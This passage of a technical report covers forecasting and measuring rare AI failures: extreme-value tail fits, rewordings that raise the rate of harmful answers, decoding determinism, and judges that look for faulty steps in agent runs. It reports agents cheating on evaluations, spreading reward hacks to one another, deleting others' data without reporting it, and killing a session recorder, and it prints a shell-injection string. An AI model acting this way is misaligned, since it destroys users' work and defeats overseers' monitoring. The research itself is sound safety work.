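Real models fall between these extremes, with elicitation probabilities that vary widely from prompt to prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used that variation to forecast the most dangerous prompts in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They first measure the elicitation probability $p$ of every test prompt, then turn it into a score:

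$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A higher probability gives a higher score. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, allows three types of tail. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the highest scores roughly follow a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The slope $a$ is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and reversing the transformation turns it back into a probability:

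$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

With 1,000 test prompts, the ten highest scores cover the range from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000. Suppose the fitted line puts the elicitation probability at one in a million at the start of that range and one in 10,000 at the end. Then $-\ln p$ falls by a third over the range, and if the line is extended, it falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The last column shows what would happen if $\ln p$ itself followed a straight line.

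| Number of prompts, $n$ | $-\ln p_n$ | Forecast for the top prompt | Straight line in $\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 | Certain |

The second logarithm in the score keeps the forecast below 1 at any scale. Without it, the line would reach a failure probability of 1 at 100,000 prompts and exceed 1 beyond that.

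Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each question. Most tests measured how likely the model was to produce one fixed harmful sentence, because that probability can be computed from the token probabilities without sampling.

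The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were more accurate with more test prompts, and 86% of those from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

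Checking for a fixed sentence misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled 100 or 500 answers per prompt and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But 500 answers are too few to measure a probability much below 0.2%, so the forecasts covered a far narrower range, which left less room for error.

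The method also worked fairly well on choices an agent might face, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. The prompts were 100,000 different sets of instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each question had two possible answers. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. When no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell-curve forecast. A multiple-choice answer is only weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

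A company may care more about whether anything will go wrong than about its worst prompt. Small risks add up over many prompts, just as they do over many tokens. Jones and colleagues used a test of 1,000 prompts to forecast the chance of at least one failure when users send up to 500,000 prompts, each only once. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

### The same question in other words

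The forecasts require an elicitation probability for every test prompt, and estimating it takes many samples if the behavior is broader than one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed, which made it practical to study how the risk changes with the wording. They had Grok-3 rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without adding tricks to get around a model's safeguards.

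Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Rewording the request as "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" raised the chance to 19%. For Llama-3.1-8B, a different rewording raised the chance from about one in 8 million to 28%.

These are the most harmful of the 25 rewrites, so a typical rewrite had a smaller effect. But a single bad wording can account for most of the average. If users were equally likely to send the original request or any of its 25 rewrites, Phi-4's average chance of a harmful answer would be at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times its chance with the original wording.

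Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to forecast the risk from unseen prompts. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is at most $\tau$. If users send $n$ prompts drawn independently from the same population, the chance that at least one exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if one prompt in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10%, a batch of 100 prompts has a 9.5% chance of including such a prompt, and a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance. If the test contains enough prompts above $\tau$ to estimate $F(\tau)$ directly, the tester can use the formula without assuming a shape for the tail. For higher thresholds, the tester has to extrapolate, as Jones and colleagues do.

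The researchers estimated $F$ from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewrites, and their forecasts for the other 70% closely matched the results. This was an easy test because almost every prompt in the 70% was a new wording of a request that also appeared in the 30%. Each request had 25 rewrites, so the chance that all of them fell in the 70% was only about 1 in 7,500.

### Random inputs and a deterministic model

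In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the extreme case where all the randomness is in the input. The model always picks its most probable token, so each input either produces the target token or doesn't, as with model B. They aimed to find what share of inputs produce it.

The researchers used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters and jumbled fragments of Python code. To find the true probabilities of output tokens, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then selected target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

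Two of the methods applied importance sampling to the inputs. One raised the probability of individual input tokens that favored the target, and the other changed the input one token at a time, which let it find useful combinations of tokens. The other two methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity or its output scores and estimated the probability from its tail, without searching for an input that produced the target.

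The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the internal activity for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. The 65,000 inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, enough to reveal an event with a probability of one in a billion. The result is reliable only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

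Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, but it can fail when finding a bad input is very hard. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, which describes the same work, gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function designed to make it practically impossible to find an input that produces a chosen output. Treating the function as random still gives an estimate of that output's probability.

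These experiments were very different from agent runs. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could filter out a single bad token, and that the behaviors people worry about involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world. The inputs also consisted of tokens chosen independently of one another, unlike text a user would write.

### Six levels of one in ten

Later work on this problem uses *multilevel splitting*, a form of the splitting described in the previous section. Its stages, or levels, are rising thresholds on a score for how close each result comes to the rare event. If $L_j$ means that the score reaches level $j$, and each of six levels has a conditional probability of 0.1, then

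$$P(\text{event}) = P(L_1)\,P(L_2 \mid L_1)\cdots P(L_6 \mid L_5) = 0.1^6$$

or one in a million.

The method can set the levels as it runs. It starts with 1,000 random inputs, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and makes the lowest of those scores the first level. It then makes small random changes to these inputs, rejecting any change that takes the score below the level, until it has 1,000 inputs again. Repeating this for six levels takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs.

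If the inputs within each level were independent, each factor would have a relative error of 9.5% and their product an error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same precision. In practice, each input resembles the one it came from, so the error is larger.

Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's benchmark, but changed the model's internal activity instead of its inputs. To guide the splitting, they used the gap between the target token's score and the highest score among the other tokens. Changing the internal activity avoids searching for a bad input, but the estimate depends on a fitted model of which activity patterns are realistic. They traced some of their worst underestimates to errors in that fit.

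Wu and Hilton had scored the methods with a penalty that was infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester facing a real risk doesn't know the true probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's adjustable penalty, mentioned in the previous section, needs no such step. For an estimate $\hat\mu$ of a true probability $\mu$, it is

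$$\int_{\mu}^{\hat\mu} \frac{t-\mu}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible and $\alpha = 1.5$, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low receive the same penalty. At $\alpha = 2$, the low estimate receives a penalty 4.8 times as large. Splitting beat QLD on two of the three models at $\alpha = 1.5$ and roughly tied on the third, while QLD, which usually overestimated, won at $\alpha = 2$.

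### Models seen only from outside

Outside testers usually can't see a model's internal activity, but RareTrap, a method from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), needs only prompts and responses. It draws 200 random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a separate, freely available model to turn them into a 40-token prompt. Small changes to the numbers produce related prompts, so splitting can be applied to the numbers.

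Eshra and colleagues looked for two kinds of runaway response: those of at least 20,000 tokens and those made up almost entirely of repetition. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the method set levels at 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. Of the prompts that reached the third level, 33.5% led to at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs. Plain sampling would have found about one such response in the same number of runs. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, the estimate was 1.3%, and in nearly all of these runs hidden reasoning used up the whole limit, so the user would have received no text.

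The ten open-weight models differed widely in how often they passed 20,000 tokens on the same prompts. Phi-4-reasoning did so every time, while Nemotron-3.5-Lightning did so in about 0.13% of cases.

The choice of prompts mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Nemotron Nano 9B passed the limit 54.5% of the time on prompts drawn from its own vocabulary and 0.93% of the time on prompts drawn from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. The prompts are random strings of tokens that few users would send, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are "not estimates of deployment prevalence."

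RareTrap agreed with plain sampling in the four cases where the two were compared. None of its estimates was below about 1 in 4,300, so the tests don't show that it would be accurate at 1 in a million. Response length also suits splitting because it rises gradually.

### How the forecasts can fail

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts in use. If one in 100,000 test prompts has a 10% failure rate, those prompts add one in a million to the average failure rate. If a new feature then makes such prompts 100 times as common in use, they add one in 10,000, even though the model hasn't changed. Attackers would be even harder to forecast, since they look for dangerous prompts.

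A developer's instructions can also change the rate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and counted runs in which they cheated, for example by looking up published solutions. Strict instructions against cheating cut the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. A rate measured with one set of instructions may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in a product that uses another.

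Forecasts also depend on correctly recognizing failures, and when failures are very rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber them. Fitting a line to the ten highest scores can make this worse, because the prompts with those scores may be the ones the judge mislabels.

Judges also miss failures. The US standards agency NIST warns that its counts of cheating cover only what its current tool detected, and that the tool may have missed some cases. According to Kouremetis, NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, whereas Kouremetis's own audit found it in 37.1% of successful runs. Some of the gap exists because the two figures count different things. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by building shortcuts into its tasks and using software to detect when an agent takes them.

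The tail may not follow a straight line, even with the right prompts and a perfect judge. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 prompts would miss the phrase 99% of the time, and the ten highest scores would then give no sign of it, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts would have a 63% chance of including it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion prompts in use requires extending the line over six.

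Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure also assume that runs are independent, which is doubtful when agents can see each other's work. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents that could cheat to pass an automated check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

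Suppose each of five agents has a 2% chance of cheating. If they act independently, all five cheat about three times in a billion. If the others can see the first agent cheat and each copies it with probability 0.94, all five cheat in about 1.6% of cases, a risk that tests of single agents would miss.

### Failures common enough to count

Many of the failures that worry users are far too common to be tail events. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The table also includes rates from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last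 column shows how many runs, each in a randomly chosen scenario, would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 271 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

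Evaluators can find a failure that happens in one run out of 125, or 0.8% of runs, without extreme value theory. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. Averages can still mislead at these rates. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs on average might cheat at that rate in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, the agent would be much less reliable than the average suggests for a user whose work resembled that one scenario.

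Most common failures do limited damage. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The other team might lose hours of work, but it could probably rebuild the file.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model rated 79% of the reports as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. These percentages don't measure how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many runs went unreported, and people are probably more likely to report serious damage.

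A catastrophe can begin with a common failure. If an agent cheats in 4.1% of runs, and one cheat in 10,000 causes an irreversible loss, the chance of such a loss is about 4 in a million per run. Ordinary testing can measure how often the agent cheats. A tester would need rare-event methods only to estimate how often cheating causes an irreversible loss, and could start them from runs in which the agent had already cheated.

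## What deterministic decoding removes and what it leaves

Deterministic decoding prevents some failures by removing the random draws that can start a chain of events ending in lost data. But an agent's runs can still differ, and some occasional failures can become certain.

### What each setting repeats

*Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable next token. In the refund example, it looks up the order every time. But it doesn't always produce the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable second token has probability 0.5 after A and 1 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.3, although the text that starts with B has probability 0.4.

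*Temperature 0* usually means greedy decoding. The softmax formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at zero, and Hydari and Iqbal explain that software usually handles this setting by picking the top token. A *fixed seed* leaves sampling on but repeats the random numbers. *Batch-invariant inference* gives a request the same scores whatever other requests the server is processing.

| Measure | What it repeats | What can still differ |
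|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | The choice of token, if the scores are the same | Scores and tool results |
| Fixed seed | The random numbers | Scores and tool results |
| Batch-invariant inference | The scores, if the context, model, software and chip are the same | Random draws and tool results |
| Recorded tool results | What the agent reads, if it makes the same calls | Scores and random draws |

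To repeat a run exactly, an engineer needs batch-invariant inference, recorded tool results, and either greedy decoding or a fixed seed.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical runs because rounding makes a model's scores depend on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two fours first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

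In passages quoted by Willison (2025), *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces varying outputs to the load on the server, which changes the batch size and so the order of the arithmetic. Servers that use CPUs or TPUs have the same problem. Hydari and Iqbal add that a server can regroup requests while it is generating text, so the batch may differ between two runs at any token. He and Thinking Machines Lab argue that the variation is usually not caused by a chip adding up partial results in whatever order they finish, which was a common explanation.

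According to *LLM-42* (2026), tiny rounding differences carry over from layer to layer and token to token until they eventually change a token. *Stochastic CHAOS* gives the example of a recipe that continues with "eggs" at probability 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. If rounding swaps the two values, a greedy decoder switches from eggs to butter. A sampler with a fixed seed would change its choice in only about one draw in 1,000, because the boundary between the two words' ranges moves by 0.001. Near a tie, greedy decoding is therefore more sensitive to rounding than fixed-seed sampling is.

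He and Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main operations so that the order of the arithmetic no longer depends on the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B then produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, reduced the slowdown to about 34%. *LLM-42* proposes a method with less overhead, in which the server generates tokens normally, verifies them and goes back if the check fails. The server does this extra work only for requests that need repeatable output.

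The guarantee holds only for a fixed combination of model, software and device, as *DiFR* (2025) points out. Moving a request to a different type of chip can therefore change the output. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, a token's route can also depend on the other requests in the batch when a sub-network's capacity is limited.

On servers without batch invariance, answers at temperature 0 can differ in substance as well as wording. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A separate judge model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 0, the label changed between attempts for 4.9% to 12.0% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it changed for 12.6% to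 23.6%. Inconsistent labeling by the judge model caused some of the changes at temperature 0, including those for at least 9 of the 81 requests whose labels changed for Qwen 2.5.

More stable answers weren't necessarily safer. The models fully complied least often at temperature 1 (3.0%), although Larsen suspects this was because their answers were less coherent.

### The case for greedy decoding

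The argument for using greedy decoding in an agent with dangerous permissions has four premises:

1. Dangerous actions come from unlikely tokens.
2. Greedy decoding never picks a token when a likelier one is available.
3. The agent does its job at least as well without random draws.
4. The agent behaves in use as it did in testing.

If all four claims were true, an agent that passed a thorough test would be safe to use. Only the claim about what greedy decoding picks is true by definition.

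Unlikely tokens explain dangerous actions only partly, at best. In the resampling studies, many of the tokens that ruined mathematical solutions were the model's most likely token. Similarly, *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) tested models on 240 short arithmetic problems and found that turning off sampling removed almost none of the errors for two of them. Mixtral-8x7B answered 30.4% correctly with greedy decoding and 30.3% at temperature 1, and Qwen2.5-3B answered 11.7% and 12.1%. Only OLMoE-7B, a base model without instruction training, did noticeably worse at temperature 1, falling from 5.8% to 3.8%. However, the prompts asked for only the final number, so an unlucky token had little chance to derail a longer calculation.

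Code security provides better evidence for low temperatures. In *DEEPGUARD*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Seed-Coder-8B to avoid security flaws and adjusted its token scores as it wrote. They tested it at three temperatures. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Temperature | Code that works | Code that works and is secure | Code that works but is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
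| 0.8 | 77.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |
| 0.4 | 82.2% | 74.7% | 7.5% |
| 0.1 | 86.6% | 80.7% | 5.9% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a low temperature keeping the model away from improbable and often vulnerable code. But their standard settings also include top-p at 0.95, which removes most of the tail at any temperature, so much of the gain probably came from picking the top token more often among several plausible ones. They didn't test greedy decoding.

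Lowering the temperature also improved security much less than changing the model did. The original Seed-Coder-8B wrote working but insecure code 23% of the time even at a temperature of 0.1. In one example of such code, a program inserts a user-supplied folder name directly into a shell command, so a user can make the program delete files by adding `; rm -rf /` to the name. If a model's most probable code contains this flaw, the model will write it every time under greedy decoding.

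In other cases greedy decoding makes an agent much less useful. *Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find the files involved in a software bug and write a report for a second model. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score for finding the right files was 0.110 with greedy decoding and 0.306 at temperature 0.9. The greedy score was lower mainly because the model wrote a report on only 21% of the tasks, compared with 72% when sampling. The reports it did write with greedy decoding were somewhat better, naming 52% of the right files on average, compared with 43% when sampling.

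A search that ends without a report causes no harm, so the greedy version could have scored better on a test that counted only harmful actions. The effect of greedy decoding also depends on the model. In the coding runs described earlier, temperature 0 cut DeepSWE-preview's score sharply but barely changed the scores of two other models.

### Three agents on a desktop

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) tested whether fully deterministic decoding makes an agent more reliable on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The ordinary setting sampled at temperature 0.7. The deterministic setting combined temperature 0 with batch-invariant inference, so rounding should not have changed any tokens. In a further setting, each agent also wrote a plan once and followed it in every run.

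Each agent attempted each task three times, and the figures imply about 360 tasks. The last column shows the net change in the number of tasks an agent solved in all three runs.

| Agent and setting | Average success | Success in all three runs | Net change in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, sampling | 32.9% | 22.2% | |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, deterministic | 29.3% | 16.6% | −20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, deterministic with fixed plan | 31.3% | 21.9% | −1 |
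| OpenCUA, sampling | 22.6% | 12.5% | |
| OpenCUA, deterministic | 25.9% | 18.0% | +20 |
| OpenCUA, deterministic with fixed plan | 26.2% | 18.8% | +23 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, sampling | 25.3% | 15.2% | |
| UI-TARS-1.5, deterministic | 29.0% | 20.5% | +19 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, deterministic with fixed plan | 26.4% | 16.9% | +14 |

Deterministic decoding made OpenCUA and UI-TARS more reliable and Qwen less so, and all three changes were statistically significant. Adding a fixed plan brought Qwen back to about where it started, improved OpenCUA only slightly further, and removed most of UI-TARS's gain. The published net change of 14 for UI-TARS with a fixed plan doesn't match its success rates, which imply a gain of about 6 tasks.

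Runs of the same task still varied with deterministic decoding. If they had repeated exactly, each task would have succeeded either always or never, and the two success rates would be equal. The gap between the rates implies that at least 19% of tasks for Qwen, 12% for OpenCUA and 13% for UI-TARS succeeded in some runs and failed in others. For Qwen, the gap was wider than with sampling.

If the decoding worked as intended, this variation came from the desktop. A window might open a moment later in one run, so the model would receive a different screenshot and might choose a different action. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested the effect of such details by making cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs. The share of tasks completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 45.4% to 41.6% for GPT-5, though only Claude's decline was statistically significant.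 Kimi 2.5's share hardly changed. These agents used ordinary sampling, so the test doesn't show how an agent using greedy decoding would react to the same changes.

Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to say exactly what counted as success, the number of tasks solved in all three runs rose by 48 for GPT-5, 22 for Claude and 9 for Kimi. They took the extra details from the scoring scripts, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. Even so, the gains suggest that some of the unreliability came from the models interpreting vague requests in different but reasonable ways.

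### Risks that a greedy test hides

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues against determinism on the grounds that a language model defines a distribution over texts, while a greedy test examines only one text per prompt. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, a product that draws 16 independent answers has about a 15% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. A greedy test would put the risk at zero if the greedy answer was harmless. Angell and colleagues measured a much larger gap between one greedy answer and 10,000 sampled ones for Llama-3.1-8B.

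*Stochastic CHAOS* also reports safety tests that compare one greedy answer with eight sampled ones. For the small model Phi-2, 60% of requests led to a harmful greedy answer and 75% to at least one harmful sample. The figures were 6% and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 3% and 28% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. *Stochastic CHAOS* concludes that more capable models look safer in greedy tests, but that these tests miss a larger share of their risk.

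These figures are weak evidence. They may not be measurements of real models, since the table's caption refers to "our simulations" and a related table's caption refers to "simulated values". The comparison also uses eight sampled answers but only one greedy answer. For Llama, a 32% chance of at least one harmful answer in eight is consistent with an average rate per answer anywhere from about 5% to 32%. A single sampled answer could therefore be slightly less likely to be harmful than the greedy answer, or much more likely.

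Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven models on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. Even at temperature 2, with truncation, an average of 91.9% of the models' greedy refusals remained refusals in a sampled answer. But depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding got a coherent answer that wasn't a refusal in at least one of ten samples. Such answers aren't always harmful, and some of the refusals were probably unnecessary, but a greedy test would miss any harmful answers among them.

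Howard and colleagues also propose combining greedy decoding with sampling. The model starts a greedy answer, and if it begins like a refusal, the software finishes and returns it. Otherwise, the software discards those tokens and samples an answer from the start. This preserved 98.3% of the greedy refusals and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for other answers. An agent could also sample its reasoning and write its commands greedily, but the sampled reasoning would still affect which command was most probable.

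The argument in *Stochastic CHAOS* mainly shows that a safety test should use the same decoding as the product. If the product uses greedy decoding, harmful answers that only sampling would produce pose no risk to its users. If the product samples, the frequency of each kind of outcome needs to stay stable, a property the paper calls *distributional reproducibility*. The paper still recommends exact repetition for some purposes, such as debugging and audits.

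### Ten thousand tasks

Suppose an agent does 10,000 different tasks, and on each one a sampled run has a 0.1% chance of a fatal action, such as deleting the only copy of a database. The expected number of fatal actions is ten, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000.

With greedy decoding, each task has only one possible run, assuming the scores and tool results don't change. If none of these runs contains the fatal action, greedy decoding prevents all ten losses. If some do, the agent takes the fatal action on those tasks every time.

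The greedy run can contain an action that appears in only 0.1% of sampled runs. Suppose a clean-up takes 20 steps, and at each step the agent either checks for a backup, with probability 0.292, or carries on without checking, with probability 0.708. A single check would reveal that no backup exists and stop the deletion. A sampled run skips all 20 checks with probability

$$0.708^{20} \approx 0.001$$

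Greedy decoding skips every check because continuing is the more likely option each time. This raises the risk from 0.1% to 100%, even though greedy decoding never chooses an unlikely token.

Let $g$ be the share of tasks on which the greedy run is fatal. The expected number of losses is then $10{,}000\,g$, so greedy decoding causes fewer losses than sampling only if $g$ is below 0.1%.

| Share of tasks with a fatal greedy run | Losses with sampling | Losses with greedy decoding | Greedy losses if the agent repeats all the tasks |
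|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05% | About 10 | 5 | The same 5 |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 10 | The same 10 |
| 1% | About 10 | 100 | The same 100 |

The company can't tell from the sampling risk alone which row applies, so it has to run the greedy agent in a simulation. If the simulation matches the real environment exactly, one run per task is enough, and the company can then block the tasks that fail. If 3,000 tested tasks produced no fatal run, the 95% upper confidence limit on $g$ for future tasks of the same kind would be 0.1%.

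Rounding can undermine this test. If the fatal command and a safe one have nearly equal probabilities, the agent may choose the safe command in the simulation and the fatal one on a busy server. Batch-invariant inference would prevent that, but only the server's operator can provide it.

### When every copy fails together

If greedy decoding fails fatally on 0.1% of tasks, it causes as many losses as sampling, but the losses are more predictable. An engineer can reproduce a failure, revise the instructions and check that the new version works. An operator who reruns the same task will get the same failure. A model update can change which tasks fail, so the company would have to repeat its tests after every update.

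Predictable failures are especially dangerous when several copies of an agent face the same situation, because the copies fail together. Suppose a company keeps copies of its database on two servers, and a separate copy of the agent cleans up each server. If each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of deleting its database, the chance of losing both is one in a million. Suppose instead that both agents use greedy decoding and receive identical instructions and files. Either both will delete their databases or neither will. If one clean-up instruction in 1,000 leads to a deletion, the chance of losing both is 1 in 1,000. The average number of deleted databases is the same either way, but with greedy decoding the second copy of the database no longer protects the company against deletion by the agents.

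Sampling provides this independence only if the risk comes from the random draws. If an ambiguous instruction makes deletion 90% likely, two sampling agents will both delete their databases 81% of the time. Conversely, two greedy agents may act differently if their contexts differ in a file name or a date.

Attackers can also exploit a shared failure. *Stochastic CHAOS* points out that a prompt that makes a deterministic model misbehave once will do so reliably. With identical settings and context, it would also work on every other copy. Sampling makes the attack less reliable, but that helps little if the attacker can keep trying. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in about 300 attempts. Greedy decoding would stop that prompt if the harmful answer was never the model's top choice, but the attacker could try other prompts until one worked.

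## Checking, restarting and voting during a run

No decoding rule reliably prevents a harmful action whose tokens all have high probability. An operator can instead monitor the agent's steps, restart runs that seem to be going wrong, or have several copies of a model vote on each step. Some of these measures act before the agent does damage, while others only sort the runs afterwards.

### Damage in runs that pass

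In one of the runs that Rahman and colleagues collected for their study of wrong steps, an agent was building a software project when the disk ran out of space. It deleted the largest directory it could find, carried on and passed the final test. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the agent had destroyed weeks of computation.

A filter on individual tokens would probably not have stopped the deletion, and the final test covered only the project, which worked. A monitor has to read the whole trajectory to detect the loss, because it must relate the command to the directory's contents and to whether another copy existed.

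Rahman and colleagues searched all their runs for unsafe actions, using a keyword scan and a language model as judge. They found 65, including 19 file overwrites, 17 deletions of data and 13 destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and the agent acknowledged the risk in only 3% of cases. One agent killed the process that was recording its session, and the task still counted as solved.

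Two models judged the roughly 1,150 solved runs. One flagged an irreversible, destructive action in 3 of them (0.3%), and the other in 14 (1.2%). At these rates, such actions are common enough for a few hundred or a thousand ordinary tests to reveal, provided someone reads the trajectories.

A simpler check that only searched for dangerous keywords would have missed 77% of the 65 actions. The human-verified step labels would have missed 54%, which were marked correct because a step counted as wrong only if it led away from a solution. Deleting a directory to free up space, for example, can bring the agent closer to a solution.

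### Finding the first mistake

If a monitor could locate the first mistake, an operator could return the run to the step before it. Rahman and colleagues gave complete runs to six general-purpose models and asked each to identify the first wrong step. The table shows the results for three of them. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Type of work | Located the first mistake | Flagged runs with a mistake | Flagged runs without one |
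|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 26.8% | 70.6% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | Software | 21.9% | 82.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 7.2% | 31.7% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Computer use | 29.9% | 97.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | Computer use | 32.3% | 97.8% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 24.6% | 92.2% | 51% |

None of the six models did better than 26.8% on software or 32.3% on computer use, but they often came close to the first mistake. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of it in 49% of the faulty software runs, which might be close enough if the operator goes back a few extra steps.

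The high detection rates in computer use are less impressive because most of those runs contained a mistake. About 75% did, so a monitor that flagged every run would be right about 75% of the time. GPT-5.5's flags were right 79% of the time, which is only slightly better.

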